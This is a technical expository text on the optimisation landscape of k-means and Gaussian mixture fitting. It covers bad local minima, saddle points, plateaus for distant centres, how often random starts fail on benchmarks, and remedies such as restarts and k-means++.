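Unlike the counterexample of Jin and colleagues, this one has no distant component. The clusters are equally large and equally spaced, and at r = 0.1 the empty gap between neighboring clusters is 18 times a cluster's half-width. Felix Arredondo and colleagues' result on small variances implies that, if the fitted variance is small enough, the likelihood loss for a large, typical sample of such data also has a local minimum near this one.

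### The pattern behind all of them

In both examples, one centre serves two components and two centres serve one. Qian and colleagues prove that these mismatches are essentially the only errors at local minima of the distortion when the clusters are strongly separated, equally large, and either uniform balls or round Gaussians. Chen and Xi prove the corresponding result for the likelihood loss and equally weighted Gaussians.

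In every local minimum, the centres and components fall into non-overlapping groups of two kinds. In a *one-fit-many* group, a single centre lies near the average of several component means. In a *many-fit-one* group, one or more centres lie near the mean of a single component. Some centres may belong to no group, and each of these is the nearest centre for only a small fraction of the data. The true means are the case in which every group has one centre and one component.

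If the data occupy a bounded region, a centre can lie so far away that its cell contains no data. In neural-network codebooks, such a centre is called a dead code. Moving it slightly doesn't change the distortion, so solutions with such a centre, called *degenerate*, can be local minima simply because the distortion is flat there. Qian and colleagues state their informal theorem for non-degenerate minima. With Gaussian data, even a distant centre's cell contains some of the tail, so the centre still has a small gradient.

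The results hold for any number of centres, not only when k = m. If there are more centres than components, the extra centres can share components with other centres while every component still has at least one. If there are fewer, at least one centre must cover several components, even at the global optimum.

The pattern still allows many bad solutions. With three components and three centres, there are three ways for one centre to cover two components while the other two centres share the third. With four of each there are 16 bad combinations, and with ten of each about 955,000, not counting relabellings or solutions with unused centres. Some of these may not be local minima for a particular mixture. If the components lie on a line, for example, one centre cannot cover the two outer components while another covers the one between them.

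### Why centres cannot share components

The theorems rule out *many-fit-many* arrangements, in which several centres jointly serve several components. To see why, take the clusters at −2, 0 and 2 again, but with only two centres. By symmetry, one solution with zero gradient has the boundary at 0. Each centre then serves one outer cluster and half of the middle one, so the centres are at ±(4/3 + r/6), or ±1.35 for r = 0.1.

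Move both centres to the right by a small distance t. This has two effects on the distortion. If no point changed cell, the distortion would rise by t², since each centre started at the mean of its points. But the boundary has also moved right by t, and the points it passed are now nearer to the left centre. If the centres are a distance D apart and the density of the data at the boundary is f, the points that change cell lower the distortion by $Df\,t^2$. The total change is

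$$(1-Df)\,t^2.$$

For r = 0.1, D is 2.7 and f is 1.67, so the distortion falls by 3.5t². The symmetric solution is a saddle point, and a small perturbation moves the boundary out of the middle cluster into one of the gaps, leaving one centre with two clusters and the other with one.

The same calculation with more centres shows that, on a line, two neighbouring centres can be part of a local minimum only if Df is at most the share of the data in their two cells. At a local minimum, the boundary between two distant neighbours must therefore lie where the data are sparse, not inside a dense cluster.

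For the likelihood loss, there is no sharp boundary, but Chen and Xi derive a very similar condition. Move centres i and j together along the line that joins them. For one data point, the second derivative of the loss is $r_i+r_j$ minus the variance, under the responsibilities, of the slopes of the individual terms $e_\ell=\tfrac12\|x-\mu_\ell\|^2$. The slopes for i and j differ by exactly the distance between the two centres, so this variance is at least $r_ir_j\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2$. At a local minimum the average second derivative can't be negative, which gives

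$$\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2\;\mathbb E[r_i(X)r_j(X)]\;\le\;\mathbb E[r_i(X)+r_j(X)]\;\le\;1.$$

The product $r_ir_j$ reaches its largest value, 1/4, when the two centres share a point equally. If the centres are 10 standard deviations apart, the average product is at most 0.01, so they can share at most 4 per cent of the data equally. A component that holds a third of the data therefore cannot lie on the border between them.

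This inequality doesn't help when the two centres coincide. Chen and Xi give an example in which two centres both sit midway between two components and a third centre sits on the third component. To show that this arrangement is not a local minimum either, one has to move the coinciding centres apart. Suppose the two components have means at −R and R, and the third is far away. If the two centres move towards different means at unit speed, the second derivative of the loss is about $-\tfrac23R^2$, which is negative.

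With these options ruled out, each component must belong almost entirely to one centre, or to several centres that are all close to its mean. The zero-gradient condition places every centre at the weighted mean of its data, so a centre that alone covers several whole components lies close to the average of their means.

The four-point rectangle is an apparent exception, because the top and bottom centres of its bad solution share the left and right clusters. That solution is a local minimum only because no data lie near the boundary between the centres. If the left and right pairs of points are replaced with round Gaussian clusters in the plane, with variance 1 and means a horizontal distance w apart, the corresponding solution has centres 0.80 above and below the midpoint, where the gradient is zero. Moving the top centre right by t and the bottom one left by t tilts the boundary through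 both clusters and changes the distortion by $-\tfrac{w^2}4t^2$, so the bad minimum becomes a saddle point for every w above zero.

### How much separation the proofs need

These theorems assume a separation far larger than in any ordinary data set. If all k clusters are the same distance apart, the theorem of Qian and colleagues requires a separation of at least $900k^4$ cluster radii, even with the smallest constant it allows. For three clusters that is 72,900 radii, while the −2, 0, 2 example has its bad minimum as soon as the separation exceeds 5.

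The error bound is equally loose. For a centre in a many-fit-one group, the distance to the component's mean is at most $24k^2/\sqrt\eta$ times the distance between clusters, where η is the separation in radii. At the smallest permitted separation this factor is 0.8, which barely constrains the centre's position. Reducing it to 0.08 requires a hundred times the separation. The bound for one-fit-many groups is slightly weaker, with 33 in place of 24. For Gaussian clusters, the conditions and bounds have a similar form, with extra terms for the tails.

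For the likelihood loss, Chen and colleagues, whose paper expands the one by Chen and Xi, impose two conditions, the first of which alone requires a separation of about 61,000 standard deviations with three components and three centres. When k = m, their conditions can be simplified, crudely, to a separation of order $\rho m^6$, where ρ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between component means. The error, measured in standard deviations, is at most of order $m^3\sqrt D$, where D is the largest distance from a component mean to its nearest centre. One-fit-many centres have a further error term that does not depend on D. Relative to the distances between the components, the errors shrink as the separation grows and vanish as the noise goes to zero.

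Chen and colleagues attribute the sixth power to their method of proof and conjecture that a separation of order $\sqrt m$ is enough. Other algorithms based on clustering are known to succeed in this range.

The one case that they work out sharply supports the view that the general bounds are loose. For three equally spaced components on a line and three centres, the errors are exponentially small in the square of the separation. Every local minimum has one of three forms:

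- the centres are at the true means;
- one centre is midway between two neighbouring components and two centres are on the third;
- one centre is midway between two neighbours, one is on the third component, and one is nearly unused.

Nobody has shown that the last form occurs. Chen and colleagues conjecture that nearly unused centres are an artefact of the proof, but such centres are hard to rule out because the loss can level off towards a "local minimum at infinity". This happens when two of the three centres move off to infinity and the remaining one settles at its optimum, the overall mean of the data. In one dimension, though, no finite solution of that kind is a local minimum.

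Fitting the same components with two centres instead of three leaves no bad local minima. Every local minimum has one centre close to an outer component and the other close to the midpoint of the remaining two. There are two such solutions, which are mirror images with the same loss, so both are global minima.

### What partial recovery is worth

Qian and colleagues and Chen and Xi both describe their results as partial recovery, because even a bad local minimum contains some of the true means, together with averages of the others. EM or gradient descent that ends at a local minimum of a strongly separated mixture has therefore found some of the true means, but the theorems put no lower limit on how many. In the m-component construction of Jin and colleagues, m − 1 centres sit on one component and the last centre covers all the others, so the solution contains only one of the m true means.

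Partial recovery doesn't limit the loss either. The solution with centres at 0, γR and γR fits the pattern perfectly, but its loss can be arbitrarily far above the minimum. In a codebook, the one-fit-many centres add the most distortion, because every point in the clusters they cover is far from its nearest centre. Putting a second centre on a cluster reduces distortion only slightly. In the −2, 0, 2 example, the second centre on the left cluster lowers the total by only r²/12.

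The theorems also do not identify which centres are the good ones, but under strong separation these can usually be identified from the data. Points from one component have variance 1 around their centre. If one centre covers two components at −R and R, its points have variance 1 + R² along the line joining the components, or 10 when R = 3. Two centres on the same component are easy to recognise because they are much closer to each other than to the rest.

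These results don't automatically extend to components that are only moderately far apart. Qian and colleagues state that some separation condition is necessary in general, and the two-centre example shows what can go wrong. Clusters at −2, 0 and 2 with half-width 0.6 still have gaps of 0.8 between them, but the density in the middle cluster is now low enough that Df is 0.80. Because this is below 1, the symmetric solution, in which two centres share three clusters, is now a local minimum.

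Chen and Xi suspect that similar many-fit-many minima appear in the likelihood loss when the components overlap heavily. Chen and colleagues leave the case of weak separation open, but they prove two facts about the likelihood loss that hold without any separation. Wherever the gradient is zero, the average of the centres, weighted by their average responsibilities, equals the mean of the data, and every centre lies in the smallest flat subspace that contains all the component means. For example, with three components in a thousand dimensions, all the centres lie in the plane through the three means, or on the line through them if the means are collinear.

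## Do saddle points and flat regions stop gradient descent?

Gradient descent slows down wherever the gradient is small. The gradient is zero at saddle points as well as at local minima, and it is almost zero for a centre far from all the data. Saddle points are the smaller problem, because gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at one that has a downward-curving direction. A centre far from the data, however, can remain almost stationary for longer than any training run.

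### Two centres in the same place

The main saddle point of the likelihood loss has both centres at the mean of the data. Take that mean to be 0, and move the centres apart to $tv$ and $-tv$, where v is a direction and t a distance. Up to a constant, the loss for one data point x is

$$\tfrac12\|x\|^2+\tfrac12t^2\|v\|^2-\log\cosh(t\,v^\top x).$$

For small u, $\log\cosh u$ is about $u^2/2-u^4/12$. Averaging over data with covariance matrix Σ gives

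$$L(t)\approx L(0)+\frac{t^2}2\left(\|v\|^2-v^\top\Sigma v\right)+\frac{t^4}{12}\,\mathbb E\left[(v^\top X)^4\right].$$

The curvature for moving the centres apart is therefore $\|v\|^2-v^\top\Sigma v$. If v has length 1, this is 1 minus the variance of the data along v, which is negative exactly when the data vary more along v than a single fitted cloud does. Moving both centres the same way always raises the loss, so a negative value makes the merged point a *strict saddle*, meaning a point of zero gradient where the loss curves downward in at least one direction.

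For components at −4 and 4, the variance is 17 and the curvature is 1 − 17 = −16. At first, each EM step multiplies the distance between the centres by 17. If they start at ±0.001, the next four positions are ±0.017, ±0.29, ±3.3 and ±4.0.

Any mixture of unit-variance components with at least two different means has a variance above 1 along some line, so its merged point is always a strict saddle. The saddle repels the centres more weakly when the true means are closer together. With means at −0.1 and 0.1, the curvature is −0.01, each EM step widens the gap between the centres by 1 per cent, and a thousandfold increase takes about 700 steps. Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality*, prove a matching bound for N samples, showing that EM needs on the order of $\log N/\theta^2$ steps from a small random start, where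 θ is the distance from each true mean to the midpoint. The final approach to the true means slows down in the same way. According to *Characterizing Learning Dynamics under Relative Reparameterization of Singular Models* (2022), when the components are a small distance ε apart, each EM step removes only a fraction of order ε² of the remaining error.

If all the data come from one unit Gaussian, the curvature at the merged point is exactly zero. That point is now the right answer, but the loss around it rises only as $t^4/4$. Each EM step changes $t$ to about $t-t^3$, so after $n$ steps the centres are still about $1/\sqrt{2n}$ from the mean. Getting within 0.1 takes 50 steps, and within 0.01 takes 5,000. Surplus centres create similar flat directions in larger mixtures. In *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures*, Wang, Charisopoulos and Fazel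 (2026) restore fast convergence in such mixtures by alternating short steps with long ones.

This slowness matters less than it seems to, because sampling noise on a loss this flat can shift the minimum by about $(d/N)^{1/4}$. With 10,000 samples in one dimension, that is about 0.1, so the extra steps needed to reach an error of 0.01 would mostly fit noise. Wu and Zhou show that, even in the worst case, about $\sqrt N$ steps of EM reach nearly the best accuracy that any method can achieve.

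### Why a random start misses the saddle

With two equally weighted components, EM converges to the saddle point where the two centres merge only from exceptional starts, such as those where the centres already coincide. A random start has zero probability of being one of these.

Gradient descent avoids strict saddles in general for a similar reason. Near a strict saddle, the loss is approximately quadratic, with a curvature λ along each of a set of perpendicular directions. A gradient step of size s multiplies the offset from the saddle in each direction by 1 − sλ, which is less than 1 where the loss curves upward and more than 1 where it curves downward. If the loss is exactly quadratic, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with no offset in the directions that curve downward.

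*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) extends this argument to starts anywhere. By the stable manifold theorem, the starting points from which gradient descent stays near a strict saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume. A start further away can converge to the saddle only if some number of gradient steps takes it onto this surface. The paper assumes a step size below 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient can change. Each step then has a smooth inverse, so running the steps backward from the surface also gives a set of zero volume. Gradient descent from a random start therefore has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. Larger steps lack this guarantee because they can send a whole region of starts to the same point.

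Later work relaxes the conditions and extends the result to other algorithms. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows saddles to form continuous families and doesn't require a single bound ℓ for the whole space. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) includes block coordinate descent and mirror descent, and *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers gradient descent that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time.

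The mixture loss needs the relaxed version because its downward curvature has no limit. With one component at 0 and centres at −M and M, the curvature for moving both centres the same way is about 1 − 0.8M. The upward curvature never exceeds 1. Jin and colleagues show this by writing the Hessian as a diagonal matrix of average responsibilities, each at most 1, minus a positive semidefinite matrix. A gradient step of any size below 1 is therefore invertible near every point. They conclude that gradient EM with such a step, started from centres drawn at random from the mixture, converges to a point of zero gradient that is almost surely not a strict saddle. The result holds for any number of equally weighted round Gaussians. They only conjecture it for full EM, because their proof relies on properties that full EM lacks.

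This helps to explain the earlier failures, where random starts usually end at bad points. In those constructions, the loss stays far above the minimum however long gradient EM runs, so slow progress alone cannot be the cause. Strict saddles cannot be the end points either. Jin and colleagues infer that the failures are most likely due to bad local optima. The inference is not quite conclusive, because a bad end point could in principle be a degenerate saddle, which has directions of zero curvature but none of negative curvature.

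### How long the escape takes

Even when gradient descent is guaranteed not to converge to a saddle point, it can stay near one for a very long time, though it usually leaves quickly. On the loss $x^2-y^2$ with step size 1/4, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. Starting from y = 0.000001, it takes about 34 steps for y to reach 1. Starting a million times closer to y = 0 takes only about twice as many.

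A chain of saddles can slow gradient descent much more than a single saddle. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a smooth loss in d dimensions on which gradient descent passes d saddles before it reaches a minimum. While it leaves one saddle, its offset in the direction it needs to escape the next one keeps shrinking. Each escape therefore takes longer than the last by a constant factor, and the total time grows exponentially with d, even when the starting point is drawn uniformly at random from a cube.

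Adding noise removes the delay on this loss. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) add a small random displacement whenever the gradient is small and they haven't added one recently. A random displacement rarely lands in the thin band of starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle. The method therefore finds a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dimension. On the loss constructed by Du and colleagues, it takes about equally long at every saddle, so its total time is polynomial in d. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) proves similar guarantees for stochastic gradient descent with added noise, although some of them require more steps in high dimension.

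Training on small random batches also makes the gradient noisy, but this noise does not always help. The proofs for noisy methods require noise that varies in every direction, and Lee and colleagues point out that sampling noise often does not. In the extreme case of merged centres, both centres have the same responsibility for every data point, so every batch moves them identically. Batch noise cannot separate them, but shifting each centre slightly and independently does.

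Du and colleagues' loss is artificial and isn't a mixture loss. With two equally weighted components, the mixture loss has only one saddle, and Wu and Zhou's bound rules out exponential delays there. With more centres and a high dimension, mixture fitting can also stall for an exponentially long time, as a later section describes.

### Centres far from the data

If a centre is far from all the data and other centres are closer, its responsibility for every data point is close to zero. Its gradient is proportional to its average responsibility, so the gradient is also close to zero.

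A single unit Gaussian with mean 0 shows how severe this can be. Put one centre at 0 and the other at a distance M. The density of the data times the far centre's responsibility is symmetric about M/2, so the far centre's weighted mean is exactly M/2. EM jumps there in one step, while gradient descent moves only in proportion to the average responsibility, which shrinks roughly like $e^{-M^2/8}$:

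| Distance M | Average responsibility | Move in one EM step | Move in one gradient step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.009 | 2.5 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.0000004 | 5 | 0.000002 |
| 20 | $10^{-23}$ | 10 | $10^{-22}$ |

Gradient descent takes about 190,000 steps to bring the centre from a distance of 10 to 5. From 20 it would take about $10^{21}$ steps, and in practice the centre would not move, because standard floating-point arithmetic rounds away a change of $10^{-22}$. On a finite sample, the weighted mean of the data that EM computes for a very distant centre is close to the data point nearest that centre, so EM, computed accurately, still brings the centre to the edge of the data in one step.

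This region is a plateau, with no minimum or saddle at any finite distance. In their 2016 paper on mixtures, Jin and colleagues note the same thing for components at −4 and 4, where the gradient at (0, R) shrinks as R grows but never reaches zero. Theorems about strict saddles don't help here, because they concern where the centres end up after unlimited time. Noise also helps little, because small displacements leave the centre on the plateau.

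With hard assignment, the gradient for a dead code (a centre with an empty cell) is exactly zero. Starting every centre on a data point prevents empty cells at the first step, unless two centres coincide.

### When one centre has almost no weight

If the weights are trainable, rather than equal and fixed as assumed so far, a centre can also drop out because the fitted mixture gives it almost no weight. *Comparing EM with GD in Mixture Models of Two Components* (Zhang, Poupart and Trimponias, 2019) studies two centres, one with a tiny weight ε. The other centre has nearly all the weight and settles at the overall mean of the data.

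What happens next depends on a number Z, the average over the data of the ratio between the density of the small centre's cloud and that of the large one. EM multiplies the small weight by Z. Gradient descent with step size s, followed by a correction that makes the weights sum to 1 again, adds $\tfrac s2(Z-1)$ to it. For equally weighted Gaussian components at −a and a, with the small centre at b,

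$$Z=\tfrac12\left(e^{ab}+e^{-ab}\right),$$

which exceeds 1 unless b is 0. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for unequal weights and any dimension. The weight therefore grows under both methods, exponentially with EM and linearly with gradient descent.

Take a = 1, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, so that Z is 1.005. EM multiplies the weight by only 1.005 in the first step, but it moves the small centre quickly despite its small weight. The centre is at about 2.3 after five steps, and the weight has grown 16-fold, to 0.0016, after six. Gradient descent hardly moves the centre, because the centre's gradient is proportional to its weight. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent adds about 0.000025 to the weight per step and takes about 60 steps to reach the same value. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, gradient descent with this step size raised the weight from 0.0001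 to 0.0015 in 100 steps.

Linear growth delays recovery, and a larger step size shortens the delay. Recovery may be slower in neural networks because they usually compute weights by applying a softmax to unrestricted scores. The gradient with respect to a centre's score then contains that centre's weight as a factor, so a centre with a smaller weight recovers more slowly.

Mixtures for binary data can trap gradient descent permanently. In a Bernoulli mixture, each data point is a list of zeros and ones, and each component has its own probability of a one in every position. Z can be below 1 in these mixtures. Suppose there are two features and two equally common components, with probabilities (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), so the two features usually agree. The overall mean is (0.5, 0.5). If the small centre is at (0.8, 0.3), it makes the features more likely to disagree than agree. Z is then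 about 0.85, so gradient descent reduces the centre's weight to zero. A centre with zero weight has no gradient, so it never moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that such points are true local minima.

EM escapes from this start. Its first two steps also reduce the weight, by about 16 per cent, but they move the centre to about (0.70, 0.62). There the component gives more probability to data in which the features agree, Z is 1.06, and the weight starts to grow. Zhang and colleagues prove that EM almost surely escapes in this way when there are two correlated features. They also prove that, for every two-component mixture, any such region that traps EM also traps gradient descent.

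The trap was common in their experiments, which used two to six components, two to six binary features and 60 random starts per combination. With unlimited data, gradient descent left at least one component unused in 10 to 68 per cent of the runs, depending on the combination, while EM never did. With two components and ten features, the solutions with an unused component had on average 72 per cent of the best possible likelihood per data point, and 53 per cent in the worst of ten test distributions. With six components and four features, the average was nearly 100 per cent.

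When the weights are trainable, the update rule can determine which local minima are reachable. It made little difference in the earlier iris experiment, which had no weights to train.

### Lloyd's algorithm can stop before a local minimum

Lloyd's algorithm can stop at a point that is not a local minimum of the distortion, although textbooks and software manuals often state that it converges to one. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) gives a counterexample with five points on a line, at −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5. When the algorithm starts with centres at 0 and 2.5, it ends with the groups {−4, −2, 0} and {1.5, 2.5} and centres at −2 and 2.

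The point 0 is now equally far from both centres. Lloyd's algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the first centre, so no assignment changes and it stops with a total squared distance of 8.5. But if the right centre moves left by a small distance t, the point 0 becomes nearer to it and the total falls by $4t-3t^2$, so the solution is not a local minimum. Assigning the point 0 to the right centre and recomputing both means lowers the total to 5.17.

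Local optimality is usually cited to a 1984 paper by Selim and Ismail. Li and colleagues trace the error to one lemma, which uses a test for local minima that is valid for convex functions. The k-means loss is concave in the assignment shares, as described earlier. Its slope for shifting a tied point from one centre to the other is zero, because the two squared distances are equal. Zero slope would rule out a decrease if the loss were convex, but a concave loss can still decrease, as it does here.

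When Lloyd's algorithm stops, a modified version checks whether any point is tied between two centres. If one is, it moves the point to the other centre, recomputes the two means, and continues. Provided that no two centres coincide, this always lowers the loss, and Li and colleagues prove that the modified algorithm reaches a local minimum after finitely many steps. Ties were common in their synthetic data, which lay on a grid of whole numbers. They were rare in real data sets with continuous measurements, where the modification brought no improvement. For such data, the textbook statement that Lloyd's algorithm stops at a local minimum is nearly always true.

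A second modification does more. It tests whether moving any single point to another cluster would lower the loss after both means have adjusted. If the point's own cluster has $n_a$ points and the other has $n_b$, the total squared distance changes by

$$\frac{n_b}{n_b+1}\|x-\mu_b\|^2-\frac{n_a}{n_a-1}\|x-\mu_a\|^2.$$

This can be negative even when the point is nearer to its own centre, so the test can also reveal a way out of some true local minima, such as the bad partition of the four-point rectangle. Moving one corner from the top pair to the bottom pair lowers the total from 9 to 6.67, and Lloyd's algorithm then continues to the best solution.

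On News20, a text data set of 2,000 points in 1,089 dimensions, this modification lowered the average loss with ten clusters by 31 per cent compared with Lloyd's algorithm from the same random starts. The average running time rose from 0.7 to 19.5 seconds. On the iris data with five clusters, the average loss fell by only 0.4 per cent. Lloyd's algorithm has especially many places to stop in high-dimensional data, for reasons a later section explains.

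Moving one point at a time cannot fix every bad optimum. In the example with large clusters at −2, 0 and 2, two centres sit on the left cluster and the third is at 1. The clusters are so large that both fractions in the formula are almost 1, so moving a point lowers the loss only if the point is already about as close to the other centre as to its own. A point at 0 is at squared distance 1 from its own centre and about 3.8 from the next nearest. Only moving a whole centre from the left cluster to the other two clusters would lower the loss.

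## How often does a random start fail, and how much do better starts and moved centres help?

The simplest way to start is to place the k centres on data points drawn at random. Suppose that there are as many centres as clusters and that the clusters are equally large, so that each centre is equally likely to land in any of them. Of the $m^m$ ways in which m centres can fall among m clusters, m! put one centre in each. An even start therefore has probability

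$$\frac{m!}{m^m}\approx\sqrt{2\pi m}\;e^{-m}.$$

The chance that a random start puts one centre in each cluster, when the clusters are equal in size, is 22 per cent for three clusters, 3.8 per cent for five and 0.036 per cent for ten. These would also be the success rates if centres stayed in the clusters where they started, but centres often move to other clusters.

### How a centre reaches an empty cluster

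Lloyd's algorithm finds the best solution for the three clusters at −2, 0 and 2 with half-width 0.1 even when it starts with two centres in the middle cluster, one in the left and none in the right. All the points in the right cluster are assigned to their nearest centre, which is the right-hand one of the two in the middle. They pull that centre to 1 or beyond. It is then too far from the middle cluster to keep any of its points, so it moves to 2.

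If two centres instead start in the left cluster and one in the middle, the middle centre is also the nearest one to the right cluster, so it takes both the middle and right clusters and settles at 1. The extra centre on the left is never the nearest centre to any point outside its own cluster, so the centres stay in the bad local minimum described earlier.

The three centres can fall among the clusters in 27 equally likely ways. Six put one centre in each cluster, and seven more put two or three centres in the middle cluster. Lloyd's algorithm succeeds from all 13, so its success rate is at least 48 per cent, more than twice the chance of starting with one centre in each cluster. It also usually succeeds when only the middle cluster starts empty. Uneven starts can succeed because a spare centre can leave its cluster if it is the nearest centre to a cluster that has none.

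### A mixture built to trap random starts

Jin and colleagues remove this escape route by nesting the components. With four components, two means lie close together near −R and two lie close together near R. With eight, a much tighter pair replaces each of the four means, and so on. For $m=2^q$ components the means are

$$\pm R\;\pm\frac R{100}\;\pm\frac R{100^2}\;\pm\dots\pm\frac R{100^{q-1}},$$

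with every combination of signs, so each split is a hundred times narrower than the one before.

The proof depends on a lemma about two distant groups of components. If each group starts with at least one centre, EM never changes the number of centres in either group. A centre in the right-hand group stays there because the data on the left already have a centre nearby, so its responsibility for them is exponentially small. Its position therefore depends almost entirely on the data on the right. The lemma holds if the groups have a radius of more than log m + 3 standard deviations and their midpoints are more than 40 radii apart.

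EM can therefore find the best solution only if the starting centres divide evenly between the two groups or all land in the same one. The chance that they all land in one group is $2^{1-m}$, and the proof generously counts that case as a success. An even division has a probability of at most 1/2, and the same problem then arises inside each group, with half as many components. If P(m) is the probability of success,

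$$P(m)\;\le\;2^{1-m}+\tfrac12\,P(m/2)^2.$$

With P(2) ≤ 1, this gives upper bounds of 0.63 for 4 components, 0.20 for 8, 0.021 for 16 and 0.0002 for 32. Each doubling of m roughly squares the bound, so it falls exponentially with m. The factor 1/2 overestimates the probability of an even division, and using the exact value lowers the first three bounds to 0.5, 0.076 and 0.0012.

When the start fails, at least one pair of components shares a single centre at every iteration, and increasing R can make the resulting loss arbitrarily high. Jin and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that, for any m ≥ 3 and any gap C, there is a well-separated mixture on which randomly started EM stays more than C above the minimum loss at every iteration, with probability at least $1-e^{-cm}$ for a constant c. Restarting doesn't solve this, because the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with m.

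Theorem 3 extends the result to gradient EM with any step size below 1. EM's own step size is at least 1, so gradient EM moves only part of the way from the old position to EM's new position. The lemma shows that both positions lie in the same interval, so any point between them does too.

Both theorems concern a mixture constructed to make the algorithm fail. For four components, the proof sets R to at least five million standard deviations, so even the closest means are 100,000 standard deviations apart. The theorems therefore rule out any general guarantee for random starts, even on well-separated round Gaussians with unlimited data, but they give no failure rate for ordinary data.

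### Failure rates on benchmark data

In 2003, Steinley examined the k-means routines of three commercial statistics packages, SPSS, SYSTAT and SAS, on 2 real and 810 simulated data sets. The packages' solutions were most likely only locally optimal, and none offered a reasonable way to try other starting points.

Sieranoja (2020), in *Clustering with kNN graph and k-means*, includes a larger test carried out with Pasi Fränti. They ran k-means 5,000 times on each of 11 synthetic data sets with known clusters. On all 11, an algorithm that reached the lowest distortion would find the right clusters, so any error comes from the algorithm and not from the loss. They counted how many true clusters lacked a centre, before and after k-means ran from random data points:

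| Data set | Clusters | Missed at the start | Missed after k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, little overlap | 15 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| S4, heavy overlap | 15 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| A1 | 20 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| A3 | 50 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| DIM32, 32 dimensions, no overlap | 16 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Unbalance, very unequal sizes | 8 | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The number of clusters that start without a centre matches what chance predicts. Drawing m centres at random from m equal clusters leaves $m(1-1/m)^m$ clusters without one on average, which is 5.3 for 15 clusters and 18.2 for 50. K-means then moves centres into about two thirds of these clusters, averaged over all 11 data sets.

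A run can repair most of them and still miss a cluster. Only 3 per cent of runs found every cluster on S1, 26 per cent on S4 and 1 per cent on A1. On six of the 11 data sets, none of the 5,000 runs succeeded. But 3 per cent is still about 10,000 times the chance that a random start puts one centre in each of 15 clusters, so almost every success on S1 began with an uneven draw.

Overlap between clusters makes the biggest difference to whether k-means succeeds. The four S sets, from the University of Eastern Finland's *Clustering basic benchmark*, each have 5,000 points in 15 Gaussian clusters in the plane and differ in how much the clusters overlap. More overlap makes the true clusters harder to tell apart, but it makes k-means more likely to find them. When clusters touch, the boundary between two centres runs through data, and the points there can pull a spare centre step by step towards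 a cluster that lacks one. When the space between clusters is empty, there are no points there to pull the centre across. In tests with two clusters, Sieranoja found that when the overlap was at least 2 per cent, k-means succeeded about 88 per cent of the time, whatever the start. With less overlap, the iterations hardly improved on the start.

The number of errors also grows in proportion to the number of clusters. On the three A sets, which have 20, 35 and 50 clusters, k-means missed 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 of them, or about 13 per cent each time.

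Unequal cluster sizes cause a different problem. In the Unbalance set, three dense clusters hold 6,000 of the 6,500 points, and five sparse clusters share the other 500. Only about one random start in 8,430 puts the required five centres in the sparse area. If no centre starts there, k-means moves only one into the sparse area and leaves the rest in the dense clusters.

Real data can also have a great many local optima. *Regional health care planning*, which groups health-care facilities by the communities that use them, ran k-means 5,000 times with 50 centres and got 5,000 different solutions. A single run that started from the result of Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger raises the distortion least, fitted better than all of them. The number of different solutions doesn't show how bad they were, since many could differ in only a few points.

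### Restarts

The simplest remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss. If each run succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p runs on average, and all of R runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$. On S1, where p is 3 per cent, the first success takes about 33 runs on average, and all of 100 runs fail about 5 per cent of the time.

The same remedy is hopeless on A3, with its 50 clusters. Sieranoja ran k-means 200,000 times from random data points on this set and recorded the average number of runs needed to reach a given number of missed clusters:

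| Clusters missed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | 11 | 54 | 428 | 11,111 | never reached |

If runs missed each cluster independently, with an average of 6.6 misses per run, about one run in 700 would miss none. The actual rate is below one in 200,000, so the number of misses must vary much less between runs than independence would imply. Restarts help only because some runs miss fewer clusters than others. Over all 11 data sets, keeping the best of 100 runs reduced the average number of missed clusters from 4.5 to about 2.

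### Starting with centres spread out

A better start avoids putting two centres in one cluster. The best-known method, *k-means++*, picks the first centre uniformly from the data points, then picks each further centre from them with probability proportional to a point's squared distance to the nearest centre already chosen.

For the four points at 0, 1, 3 and 4, suppose the first centre is at 0. The squared distances from it are 0, 1, 9 and 16, which add up to 26, so the second centre is at 1 with probability 1/26, at 3 with probability 9/26 and at 4 with probability 16/26. It lands in the other pair 96 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent if the three remaining points were equally likely.

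The advantage is larger for tight clusters. With the three clusters at −2, 0 and 2, k-means++ puts one centre in each about 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for uniform draws. Points in a cluster that already has a centre contribute only a tiny share of the total squared distance, so k-means++ almost always draws the next centre from another cluster.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii prove in *k-means++* that, for any data set, the expected distortion of the starting centres is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the lowest possible, and Lloyd's algorithm never increases it. Uniform draws have no such bound, since in the three-cluster example the bad solution can be arbitrarily many times worse than the best. But the k-means++ bound is loose. For 50 centres the factor is about 47, which rules out arbitrarily bad results on average but does not guarantee that every cluster gets a centre.

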